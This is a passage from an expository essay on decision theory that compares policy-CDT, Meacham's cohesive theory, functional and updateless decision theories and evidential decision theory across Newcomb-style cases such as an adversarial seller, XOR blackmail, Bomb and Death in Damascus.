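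The buyer would do better to assess his policies on Saturday, before the seller makes her forecast. Committing to buy nothing would then be worth zero, while committing to buy a box would be worth −25 cents, because the seller would probably foresee which box he would buy. One might therefore tell the agent to assess policies from some moment before the first decision in the story.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which policy-CDT's advice depends on whether the agent faced an unrelated decision before the prediction. On Thursday, she decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday, a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Under policy-CDT, she should do on Saturday what she would have committed herself to at the time of her first decision. That was on Thursday, before the scan, when a commitment to one-boxing would probably have caused the predictor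 to put the million in the box, so she should take one box. Without the peppermint, her first decision would be the one on Saturday, after the scan, and she should take both. When she was offered the peppermint, she may have thought it very unlikely that she would ever see the boxes.

Offering the buyer a peppermint on Saturday would rescue him in the same way. He would then have to refuse the boxes on Tuesday, whereas without the offer he could buy a box. Policy-CDT violates separability here. Resolute choice does too, and McClennen's followers accept that, but McClennen's agent can point to a resolution she made. The buyer made none, and it is hard to believe that the offer of a peppermint can take the place of one.

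Oesterheld and Conitzer add a version in which the seller offers the cancellation to the buyer's wife. The couple share a bank account, hold the same beliefs and use the same decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes. It isn't clear whether policy-CDT should treat Monday's and Tuesday's decisions as parts of one policy when two people make them. If not, the wife still pays, and the couple are as badly off as a single buyer who follows ordinary CDT.

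### The strategy she would have chosen at the start

Meacham avoids the peppermint problem by always going back to the same place, the beginning. His "cohesive" theory assesses comprehensive strategies. Such a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her credences, her desires and the acts open to her. The value of a strategy S is

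Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where the sum runs over the ways the world might be, iu(w) is how much the agent initially valued w, and ic(w : S) is an initial credence. In the causal version, it is her credence that w would come about if she followed S. In the evidential version, it is her credence in w given that she follows S. She finds the best strategy by this measure and does what it prescribes for the problem in front of her.

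Unlike McClennen's theory, this one does not require her to have made a plan. She still uses what she has learned, because the strategy prescribes different actions for different beliefs. Her later evidence is excluded only from the ranking of strategies. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the start if she had been able to.

If the predictor examines her when she is an adult, she should take one box on either version, because binding herself at the start would have both caused and indicated a full box. For the same reason, the buyer should refuse the seller's boxes, with or without a peppermint. The versions differ if the predictor made his forecast before she was born. No commitment of hers could then have influenced him, so she should take both boxes on the causal version but still only one on the evidential version.

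Meacham defends the theory by attacking an argument used to excuse its rivals. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The first is half the apple, the second a quarter, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, an outcome worth −10. One more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so each time she does better to accept. She ends up with the whole apple but is expelled, for a total of −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly all of the apple and stayed in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the case shows how useful it is to be able to bind oneself, and is not an objection to the theory Eve followed.

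Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has more acts available, and so faces a different problem. A theory's performance in that problem doesn't answer a complaint about its performance in the original one. Blaming the inability to bind oneself would be fair if no theory could have helped Eve without binding, but the cohesive theory does help her. The reply also applies to a follower of CDT who pays the seller's 20 cents and blames the loss on being unable to bind himself.

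Many people ask Meacham why an agent should care what seemed best by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He answers that if "best" means the highest expected utility now, the question assumes that the standard theory is correct. That seems right, but it only shows that the objection isn't neutral between the two theories. He argues for his own theory on the ground that it gives more intuitive advice than its rivals, and this has to be settled case by case.

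### Choosing the output of a procedure

If a predictor made his forecast before the agent was born, no commitment of hers could have causally affected it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose functional decision theory (FDT), on which that doesn't matter. An agent who follows FDT regards her decision procedure as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals as inputs and outputs an act. She asks which output of that function would have the best results.

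They explain the idea with calculators. If two working calculators add 6,288 and 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Anyone who asks what the first would show if the sum were different must suppose that the second would change too. An accurate predictor has something like a second calculator, a model of the agent that works through the same problem. When the agent considers taking both boxes, she must therefore suppose that the model takes both too and that the opaque box is probably empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she calculates the same expected values as she would under EDT and takes one box. In the seller's case, she expects to lose 25 cents by buying either box and nothing by refusing, so she refuses.

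The function has the same output whenever somebody computes it, so she doesn't need to return to any particular moment. It doesn't matter whether the forecast came before her birth or whether anybody offered her a peppermint, and the theory works in the one-stage Adversarial Offer.

FDT does not treat every correlation as a reason to act. Suppose that a gene makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, but the gene doesn't work through anybody's reasoning, so a follower of FDT who enjoys smoking will smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by arguing that a follower of CDT would bind herself in advance to take one box, but would have no interest in binding herself not to smoke, since that would not change whether she has the gene.

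The main difficulty is that she has to suppose something impossible. If her procedure outputs "one box", it does so as a matter of mathematics, so supposing that it outputs "both" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard this as a technical problem, since mathematicians reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

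Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks the trouble is more serious. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, the agent could derive from "my procedure outputs 'both'" that the opaque box is empty, and also that it holds a million. It is also unclear what she should keep fixed. If supposing a different answer to this problem changed the procedure's answers to other problems, she might choose an act here because a different act has advantages elsewhere. Schwarz sees no reason why she shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is perfectly possible and would turn FDT into something closer to a theory of dispositions.

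The two suppositions can lead to different advice. In a case Schwarz calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. If he follows FDT, he therefore has children and is miserable, whereas if he follows CDT, he remains childless and avoids that misery. Theories that count only the effects of the man's own disposition don't have this result, because his disposition can't have influenced his father. A defender of FDT could question whether father and son computed the same function from the same beliefs, but if they did, FDT still recommends having children.

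### Seeing the million first

In a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put the million in one box only if he expected her to take that box alone when she saw the money. If she sees the million, under CDT she should take both boxes. The same is true under EDT, because she can't learn anything from her choice about a box she can see into. A follower of FDT takes only the box with the million.

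Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a case of Parfit's. A driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He can't make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in the city, paying no longer benefits her. If she knows she will reason this way, she can't honestly promise to pay, and he drives on. Many people think she should pay the driver but would take both transparent boxes, although paying him and taking only one box each mean giving up $1,000 after receiving a benefit that depended on giving it up. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about such cases aren't reliable. Gratitude may explain some of the difference, since the driver has saved her life.

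In the transparent problem, an agent who takes both boxes whatever she sees will win, on average,

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

while an agent who has bound herself to leave the $1,000 whenever she sees the million will win

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

Binding is therefore worth $979,010, and a follower of CDT or EDT would pay almost that much for it in advance. But the predictor is interested in what she will do, not why. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that an agent who acts as she would have bound herself to act does just as well. She needs no foresight, since she can see the boxes first and then work out what she would have bound herself to do. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a major advantage, because binding takes planning and can be expensive.

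MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to find out what such an agent has to do differently. A causal graph has a point for each variable in a problem and an arrow for each direct influence. A mechanised graph has further points for whatever determines how each variable behaves. For the decision, this is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule influences both the decision and the forecast. If D is the decision, R the rule, O what the agent has observed and U her winnings, a follower of CDT chooses the act d that maximises

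E[U | do(D = d), O]

where "do" means that she supposes the decision changed from outside, without any change in the rule behind it. The forecast therefore stays the same. To act as she would have bound herself to, she has to choose the rule r that maximises

E[U | do(R = r)]

and two things are different. She chooses a rule instead of an act, and she leaves out what she has observed.

In the transparent problem, neither change is enough by itself. If she compares rules but still takes the million as given, the forecast can't vary, and a rule of taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. If she ignores the million but compares only acts, the forecast again can't vary, with the same result. Only when she makes both changes does taking one box come out better. MacDermott and colleagues compare the advice of such updateless theories with that of the standard ones:

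| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | both | both | defect |
| FDT that takes account of observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT also advises taking one transparent box, and it does so without FDT's impossible suppositions, so those suppositions are not what makes FDT's followers take one box. They do make a difference in the last column. Changing one's own rule has no physical effect on a copy in another room, but if the same function determines both choices, a different output would mean that the copy chooses differently too. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover such connections by observation and experiment.

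Updateless CDT has been treated as another name for policy-CDT, but the two can recommend different choices in the one-stage Adversarial Offer. In a mechanised graph of that problem, the buyer's rule influences the seller's forecast. Updateless CDT therefore values refusing at zero and buying either box at −25 cents, so the buyer refuses. Policy-CDT, as Oesterheld and Conitzer describe it, considers only the commitments he could make once his decisions begin. By then the seller has already made the forecast, so he buys a box. Updateless CDT protects him because it lets him choose as if he were setting the rule that the seller examined. A follower of CDT will reply that he can't set that rule now, any more than he can refill the boxes. Evaluating rules instead of acts answers this objection only if the agent may also choose a rule for the past.

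The commitment also has no downside only if the agent is certain to keep it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so on the cohesive theory she should go. Meacham accepts this counterintuitive consequence. Similarly, the buyer's best strategy on Monday is to decline the cancellation and buy nothing, so the theory could recommend declining even if he is so likely to weaken that he would do better to pay for the cancellation.

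### The Bomb case

Schwarz thinks it can be absurd to ignore what one has seen. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer asks for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a position again. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose not to be.

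The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a harsher example, known as Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor, now dead, put a bomb in it if he expected her to take the right-hand one. His chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. She sees a bomb in the left-hand box, and it will burn her to death if she takes that box. No one else is left in the universe, so her choice can't affect anybody's later behaviour.

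She can live for $100. But if she follows FDT, she compares two policies for what to do on seeing a bomb. If her policy is to take the right-hand box, she will almost certainly lose $100. If it is to take the left-hand box, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left it empty, and she will burn only if he made a mistake. Let L be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad for her as burning to death. The second policy is better when

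L ÷ 10²⁴ < $100

that is, when L is less than $10²⁶. People run far greater risks of death to save $100, so nearly everyone's preferences meet this condition. She should therefore take the box with the bomb in it. If she does, the predictor must have made his one mistake, and she knows it.

The case affects some views in this family more than others. McClennen's theory requires her to take the bomb only if she had resolved to take the left-hand box. Gauthier's revised principle allows her to choose the right-hand box if she no longer has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Meacham's theory requires her to take the bomb if she could have bound herself before the forecast. The version of FDT that takes account of observations allows her to pay the $100, because the bomb is plainly there whatever her procedure outputs.

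On that last theory, the buyer should also refuse. He can't see into the seller's boxes, so he has no observation to ignore, and to justify refusing he needs only a theory on which the forecast varies with his choice. Someone who thinks Bomb is a decisive objection to ignoring what one has seen can therefore still hold that keeping to "never buy" is rational, but they would have to give up the million in the transparent problem and the lift out of the desert.

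### Replies

Defenders of FDT answer that one should judge the policy, not its unluckiest result. Of a trillion trillion agents who would take the left-hand box, about one will find a bomb, and the others will each save $100. Yudkowsky and Soares say something similar about the desert, where, they write, the agents who wouldn't have paid are lying dead. But the cases differ in when the agent has to make a sacrifice. An agent who would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million will usually see it, so she makes her sacrifice when her policy has succeeded. In Bomb, the agent makes the sacrifice only when the policy has failed. FDT gives this difference no weight, though it may explain why many people who would pay the driver would not take the bomb.

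A 2026 proposal for a "pragmatic" functional theory compares Bomb with ransomware. An extortionist encrypts a company's files only if he expects the company to pay. A company that never pays is safe unless he misjudges it, in which case it loses its files. Few people would call the company's policy insane because of that one loss. According to the proposal, the dispute about Bomb is an old one from game theory, over whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial, and the word "rational" cannot settle it. The comparison makes the advice less strange, but a real company that refuses to pay also discourages other extortionists, while MacAskill's agent has nobody left to discourage.

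The same proposal tries to do without impossible suppositions. MacAskill had objected that there may be no fact about whether two machines run the same procedure. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one does not. On the pragmatic theory, it is enough that someone can translate the results of one into those of the other. The agent proceeds in four steps:

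1. She works out what she should do under CDT and how much it is worth.
2. She looks for processes in the world that probably match her own decision-making, using ordinary evidence such as tests, track records or shared computer code.
3. For each match, she works out the best choice on the assumption that the other process will go the same way, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.
4. If that choice is worth more than the one from the first step, she makes it. Otherwise she follows CDT.

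In Newcomb's problem, let m be the probability that the predictor's model matches her, and p her credence that the box would be full anyway. For simplicity, assume that a real match is perfect. Taking one box is then better when

m × (1 − p) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

that is, when m × (1 − p) is above 0.001. This is the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which was also the threshold in Sjölander's comparison of EDT with CDT.

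The seller causes more trouble. In the first step, the buyer values a purchase at 50 cents or more. In the third, he finds that the best he can do if the seller's model matches him is to refuse, which is worth nothing. Zero is less than 50 cents, so in the fourth step he falls back on CDT and buys. The procedure fails because it compares the new choice with CDT's own estimate of the old one, and the seller profits precisely because that estimate is too high. The buyer would have to value the purchase, too, on the assumption that she may have foreseen it. With probability m of a match, and her usual accuracy of 75% when there is one, a purchase that CDT values at 50 cents is worth

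m × (−$0.25) + (1 − m) × $0.50

which is negative when m is above two-thirds. With this change the pragmatic theory tells him to refuse a seller whom he has good reason to think can read him, and to buy from one who is probably guessing.

Another proposal from 2026 gives up the claim that taking the bomb is rational and treats FDT and its relatives as theories of commitment. Such theories specify what it would be good for an agent to have committed herself to, whereas theories of decision specify which choice is rational. Everyone can agree that she gains by resolving today always to act as it would have been good to have committed herself to act. When she later pays the driver, she acts out of something like loyalty to her past self. In Bomb, she may think that taking the left-hand box is a terrible mistake and still be unable to betray the commitment.

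This makes the behaviour easier to understand, and it needs no suppositions about changing the past. It also gives up most of what the views in this family are meant to show. If the agent is right to make the commitment but her later act is irrational, the proposal adds to Lewis and Parfit's view only that one should acquire a very general rule. It then faces the toxin puzzle, since she has to form an intention that she expects to have no reason to carry out. Its supporters answer that people do this all the time, as when they decide in the evening to get up early, and that whether anyone could do it with a bomb in front of them is an empirical question. It is also not obvious that everyone gains from such a sweeping resolution, since in commitment races it is dangerous to commit before one knows much.

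Schwarz, like MacIntosh, would produce the useful behaviour by changing what the agent wants. A proud victim, for example, refuses a blackmailer under ordinary CDT. A dislike of being exploited could protect the buyer in the same way. When he is sure of refusing, a purchase is worth $1.625 to him under CDT, so he will keep to "never buy" if his dislike of giving in outweighs that amount. He would then act rationally by anyone's standard, but a buyer who cared only about money would still need one of the other theories to justify refusing.

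## The evidential view: no switch against this seller, but a reason to switch in other cases

A buyer who cares only about money can justify refusing the seller's boxes by following EDT. Like a follower of CDT, he compares the options at the moment of choice, but he values each box assuming that he buys it. Buying either box would be a sign that the seller had left it empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents by buying and nothing by refusing. On Monday he also declines to pay 20 cents to cancel the offer, because he expects to refuse it anyway.

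Against this seller, he does as well as someone who follows the rule "never buy". He does better than that person if the seller predicts less accurately. If the seller is right only 60% of the time, a box he buys is full with probability 0.4 and is worth 20 cents more than its price on average, so he buys one, while the person with the rule misses the profit. The rule is better if he overestimates his chances of getting a full box. If he thinks the seller is right 60% of the time but the true figure is 75%, he will buy and lose 25 cents on average.

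On the evidential view, a buyer who needs the rule "never buy" to protect him has already made a mistake. Ahmed's *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* (2018) traces CDT's guaranteed losses to the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, from which they may ignore evidence any observer can see. The seller's scheme fits this account, since a buyer who follows CDT disagrees with everyone else about the box he buys, but only while he is choosing it. A follower of CDT can still reply that choosing a purchase is different from forecasting it.

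The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* describes a related argument by Ahmed. Two-boxers often rely on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports a version of it for sequences of choices, which CDT violates in a case called Newcomb Insurance. A buyer who pays the 20 cents also violates the version for sequences, since he knows that he would be 20 cents better off if he refused both offers.

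A follower of EDT also doesn't need to bind herself in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) considers an agent who can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that will cost her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Under CDT she should sign, because the contract makes one-boxing the better choice later and so causes the predictor to fill the box. Under EDT she should not, because she will take one box anyway. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, she expects $990,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it.

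### Paying not to look

EDT loses this advantage when both boxes are transparent. An agent who follows EDT can already see what the boxes contain, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. She would take both boxes even if she saw the million, so a good predictor will rarely put it there.

An evidential decision theorist would therefore pay not to see what is in the opaque box. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version in which the experimenters will tell her what is in it unless she pays them $1. She knows that if they tell her, she will take both boxes whatever they say, so she expects to hear that the opaque box is empty. If she stays ignorant, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1 million. She pays the dollar, though she could have kept it by letting them tell her and taking only the opaque box regardless.

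Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. They regard information as a tool, and a rational agent should never expect a tool to make her worse off, since she can choose not to use it. A follower of EDT doesn't have that choice, because once she knows what is in the box, she has to consider that knowledge when she decides.

### The next act or the whole policy

She might hope to solve the problem by evaluating her whole policy instead of one act at a time. Everitt, Leike and Hutter found two ways to extend EDT to an agent who alternates between acting and observing. They differ in what she treats as evidence about her next observation, e. If h is everything that has happened so far, the action version uses

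P(e | h, her next act)

and the policy version uses

P(e | h, everything she would do from now on).

CDT has only one such extension, because a follower of CDT does not treat her own future acts as evidence about anything they don't cause. In both versions of EDT, an agent may adopt only a policy she would still want to follow at each later stage.

Everitt and colleagues apply the two versions to a Newcomb's problem in which the agent first decides whether to look into the opaque box. Before she does anything, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the act of looking is not evidence of either. The predictor is right 99% of the time about whether she will take one box or two.

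| | Action version | Policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In the policy version, her later choice is already evidence when she decides whether to look, so looking and then taking one box appears as good as not looking. But she can't adopt that policy, because if she sees the million she will prefer to take both boxes. In both versions, therefore, she should not look and should take one box. She knows that if she looks she will take both, which is worth $501,000 in the action version and $11,000 in the policy version. So she would pay up to $489,000 not to look in the action version and up to $979,000 in the policy version. The policy version's figures fit the predictor's record better, since people who take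 both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty.

Evaluating whole policies is therefore not enough for her to take only one transparent box. On the theories where she leaves the $1,000 behind, she must also rank policies without using what she has seen.

The two versions can also recommend different acts. In another case from Everitt and colleagues, half the population has a parasite that makes people fond of kittens and will later make them ill, a loss of 10. A doctor can remove it for 4. Petting a kitten is harmless and worth 1, but four in five infected people pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with one in five healthy people. A follower of EDT would therefore leave a kitten alone. For simplicity, we can assume that he will almost certainly never meet one. In the action version, he has a 50% chance of being infected and an expected loss of 5 if he stays at home, so he goes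 to the doctor. In the policy version, the fact that he would leave a kitten alone is evidence that he is healthy. This lowers his chance of infection to 20% and his expected loss to 2, so he stays at home.

In the original case, healthy people always meet a kitten and infected people meet one one time in five. Staying at home is then worth about −4.3 in the action version and −3.5 in the policy version. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the better option still differs between the two versions.

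The policy version may be too optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in the similar case of the smoking gene, if everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so people could learn nothing about their genes from not smoking. Likewise, a man who leaves kittens alone because he follows EDT may learn little from statistics about people who pet them whenever they feel like it.

### XOR blackmail

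A predictor can also make a follower of EDT pay for good news. Soares and Fallenstein devised the standard case, called XOR blackmail after the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts, without error, what she would do if she received a letter from him. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

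1. She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. She has termites, and she will not pay him on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. Once she has it, paying means that the first statement is true and refusing means that the second is, so

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

and under EDT she pays. To see what she gets for her money, suppose that one house in ten has termites.

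| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

People who would pay have termites exactly as often as people who would refuse. They differ only in when they hear from the predictor. Someone who would pay gets a letter nine times in ten and loses an average of $100,900, while someone who would refuse gets a letter one time in ten and loses an average of $100,000. Being willing to pay therefore costs $900 on average without reducing the risk of termites. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying can't remove termites that are already there.

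The predictor doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose he is right 90% of the time about what people would do, whether or not they have termites. Among people who receive a letter, about 1.2% of those who pay have termites, compared with 50% of those who refuse. Her expected loss is then about $13,200 if she pays and $500,000 if she refuses, so she still pays.

One common defence of EDT does not help here. Ellery Eells argued that the smoking gene can influence an agent's choice only through her desires. If she notices the desire to smoke, a "tickle", she already has the bad news and smoking adds nothing to it, so a follower of EDT can smoke. In XOR blackmail, the predictor's condition concerns what she actually does, so her payment is still informative even if she knows her own desires perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she already knows that she will. She would refuse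 only if her credence that she will pay were exactly zero, because she could not then evaluate paying.

### The charge of managing the news

Lewis complained, with Newcomb's problem in mind, that EDT recommends managing the news, as an ostrich supposedly does when it buries its head. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with the charge but think he chose the wrong example, since functional decision theory and Meacham's cohesive theory also recommend one-boxing, though not because it is good news. They think XOR blackmail supports the charge better, and they offer a case of their own in which the only predictor is the agent himself.

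John's captors toss a fair coin. They will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they show him a light in each of two rounds. After tails, the light is red with probability 0.9 and otherwise green, and after heads these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later light will be red. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. John now sees red, and he is certain that he makes the same decision every time he does.

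If he doesn't pay, his credence in tails is 0.9. If he does pay, this may be the second round, and he may have rigged the light himself. After tails, a person who pays sees red with probability 0.9 in the first round and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 in the second. After heads, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. On seeing red, his credence in tails is therefore

(0.9 + 0.99) ÷ (0.9 + 0.99 + 0.1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.867.

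Under EDT he pays, because paying is a sign that torture is about three percentage points less likely, and that reduction is worth far more to him than a dollar.

John's payment has no effect on the coin. The captors torture half of those who pay and half of those who don't, and those who pay also lose an average of $1.09. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. The sufferer pays the company to send false alarms too, so that each warning will be less alarming. Even a follower of EDT would not buy the false alarms, but she would be glad to learn that she had bought them in the past, and John pays now to have evidence that he paid before.

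The figure of 0.867 depends on a disputed question about evidence that a person may encounter twice. On one view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, and his credence in tails is about 0.84 whether he pays or not. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that John never has the same experience twice. They also suggest replacing the memory loss with a pair of twins who are sure to make the same choice.

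Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's reply to the general charge: a theory can be ostrich-like in several senses, some of which apply to every standard theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. He prefers to reserve the word for a theory that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but John still wastes his dollar, whatever the mistake is called. An evidentialist could also require that an act still look best once the agent is sure of choosing it. This would probably stop John from paying, but it sometimes rules out every option.

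John's case is especially awkward for people who defend EDT by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells had already turned that argument against EDT with a complicated case in which followers of EDT are certain to end up poorer than followers of CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein, citing Ahmed, object that the two agents in that case have different expectations about themselves and so face different problems. The objection is weaker against a comparison of two groups who face the same coin and lights and differ only in whether they pay.

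### Deciding afresh

With both the transparent boxes and the letter, the agent would pay beforehand to bind herself to an act that she will later reject. Before she looks into the boxes, a commitment to take only one is evidence that the million is there. Once she has seen the million, nothing she does can be further evidence of it. In XOR blackmail, a commitment to refuse to pay is evidence that no letter will come, but not evidence about termites. Once the letter has come, refusing can no longer be evidence that it won't, and the condition for sending it makes refusing evidence of termites. If one house in ten has termites, binding herself to refuse is worth $900 to her.

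Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a loss of evidential control. They compare it to the loss of causal control that followers of CDT use to explain why they would bind themselves to one-boxing only before the prediction. They cite Ahmed and Huw Price in defence of the view that an agent's assessments before and after such an event should differ. On that view, she is not inconsistent if she decides afresh each time, because she uses all the evidence she has at each point, and she had less when she formed her earlier preference.

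Oesterheld and Conitzer do not extend this excuse to the buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday, since he learns nothing before Tuesday and is certain to lose money. They note that defenders of such changes of mind often argue that no one can exploit them with a Dutch book.

However, the predictor in XOR blackmail can guarantee that a follower of EDT loses money. Suppose he offers, before sending anything, to drop the scheme for $500. She knows that she would pay if a letter came, so she expects to lose an average of $900 to him if she declines, and she accepts. She is then $500 poorer whether or not she has termites, although she could have declined the offer and ignored any letter. The remaining difference between her and the buyer is that a letter would give her new evidence. But she already knows what a letter would mean and how she would respond, so it could not lead her into a mistake by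 surprising her.

A follower of EDT therefore has a reason to adopt the rule "ignore such letters" if she can bind herself to it before one arrives. If she can't, she will think it irrational to keep to the rule once she receives a letter, and she is in much the same position as a follower of CDT who has resolved to take one box. She must also avoid making the rule too broad. Suppose a different predictor writes to everyone, and first puts termites in the houses of those he expects to refuse. People who would pay him lose $1,000, but someone who had bound herself never to pay any predictor would lose $1,000,000.

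## The view that one should be unpredictable instead of simple

The rule "never buy" protects a buyer even if the seller foresees that he will follow it. He could instead try to be unpredictable. If he picks one of her two boxes by tossing a coin, and she cannot predict how the coin will land, he gains at least 50 cents on average, while a buyer who always refuses gains nothing. Some defenders of CDT think that its followers can get a similar result without a coin, because their deliberation never settles on either box.

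### Death in Damascus

The standard example of such deliberation comes from Gibbard and Harper, who adapted an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper add that Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks earlier from very reliable forecasts. The man dies if he is in the city the book lists for him, and otherwise he lives.

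Suppose that the forecasts are right 90% of the time, whichever city people choose, and that the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is q. His credence that the book lists Aleppo is then

0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer. If q is 0.2, he thinks there is a 0.26 probability that the book lists Aleppo, so Aleppo looks much safer than Damascus and he begins to expect to go there. When q reaches 0.6, that probability is 0.58, and Damascus looks safer.

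Philosophers call this decision instability. Gallow writes in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* that CDT's permissions can be fickle, meaning that an act may be permissible until the agent becomes confident that she will choose it. Newcomb's problem doesn't create this instability for a follower of CDT, because taking both boxes still looks $1,000 better however sure she is that she will do it. In Damascus, however, neither staying nor leaving is ratifiable.

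### Where deliberation ends

Brian Skyrms worked out how an agent's credences might change during such deliberation, and *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) applies his account to the man in Damascus. At each step, the man compares the two cities using his present credences. He becomes more confident that he will choose the one that looks better, revises his credence about the appointment book to match, and compares the cities again. If he revises in large steps he may swing back and forth, but if the steps get smaller he ends up at q = 0.5. This is an equilibrium of his deliberation, because both cities then look equally safe and he has no reason to revise further.

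The equilibrium need not be an even split. Suppose that survival is worth 100 to him and the journey reduces his payoff by 10. Staying is then worth 100 × (0.1 + 0.8q), and leaving is worth 100 × (0.9 − 0.8q) − 10. The two values are equal, at 45, when q is 0.4375.

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) starts from the maxim, named after Edith Piaf's song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decision. He considers instability a real problem for CDT and proposes a "deliberational" version of the theory to avoid it. On this version, as Armendt explains, a rational person must be at equilibrium when she decides. Arntzenius also identifies her state of belief with a mixed act, meaning an act that leaves the choice to chance. A man who gives each city a credence of one half when he acts therefore performs a 50–50 mixture of staying and leaving, which is ratifiable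 even though neither staying nor leaving is.

Joyce, in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, reaches the equilibrium by a different argument. An agent should not decide until she has used all her available information about what her acts are likely to cause, and she gains some of this information simply by deliberating. Once she has taken it all into account, the options are tied and she may pick either. Joyce doesn't share Arntzenius's worry about regret, and thinks an agent can rationally do something she knows she will regret.

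Armendt thinks that CDT needs neither of these additions. The theory compares the options by the agent's current credences, and if she has to stop deliberating early, the act that looks best at that moment is the rational one. Deliberation takes time that she could spend on other things, so it may be sensible to stop before reaching equilibrium. In practice, on all three views, an agent who sees that her deliberation is heading for a tie can skip the rest of it and just pick an option.

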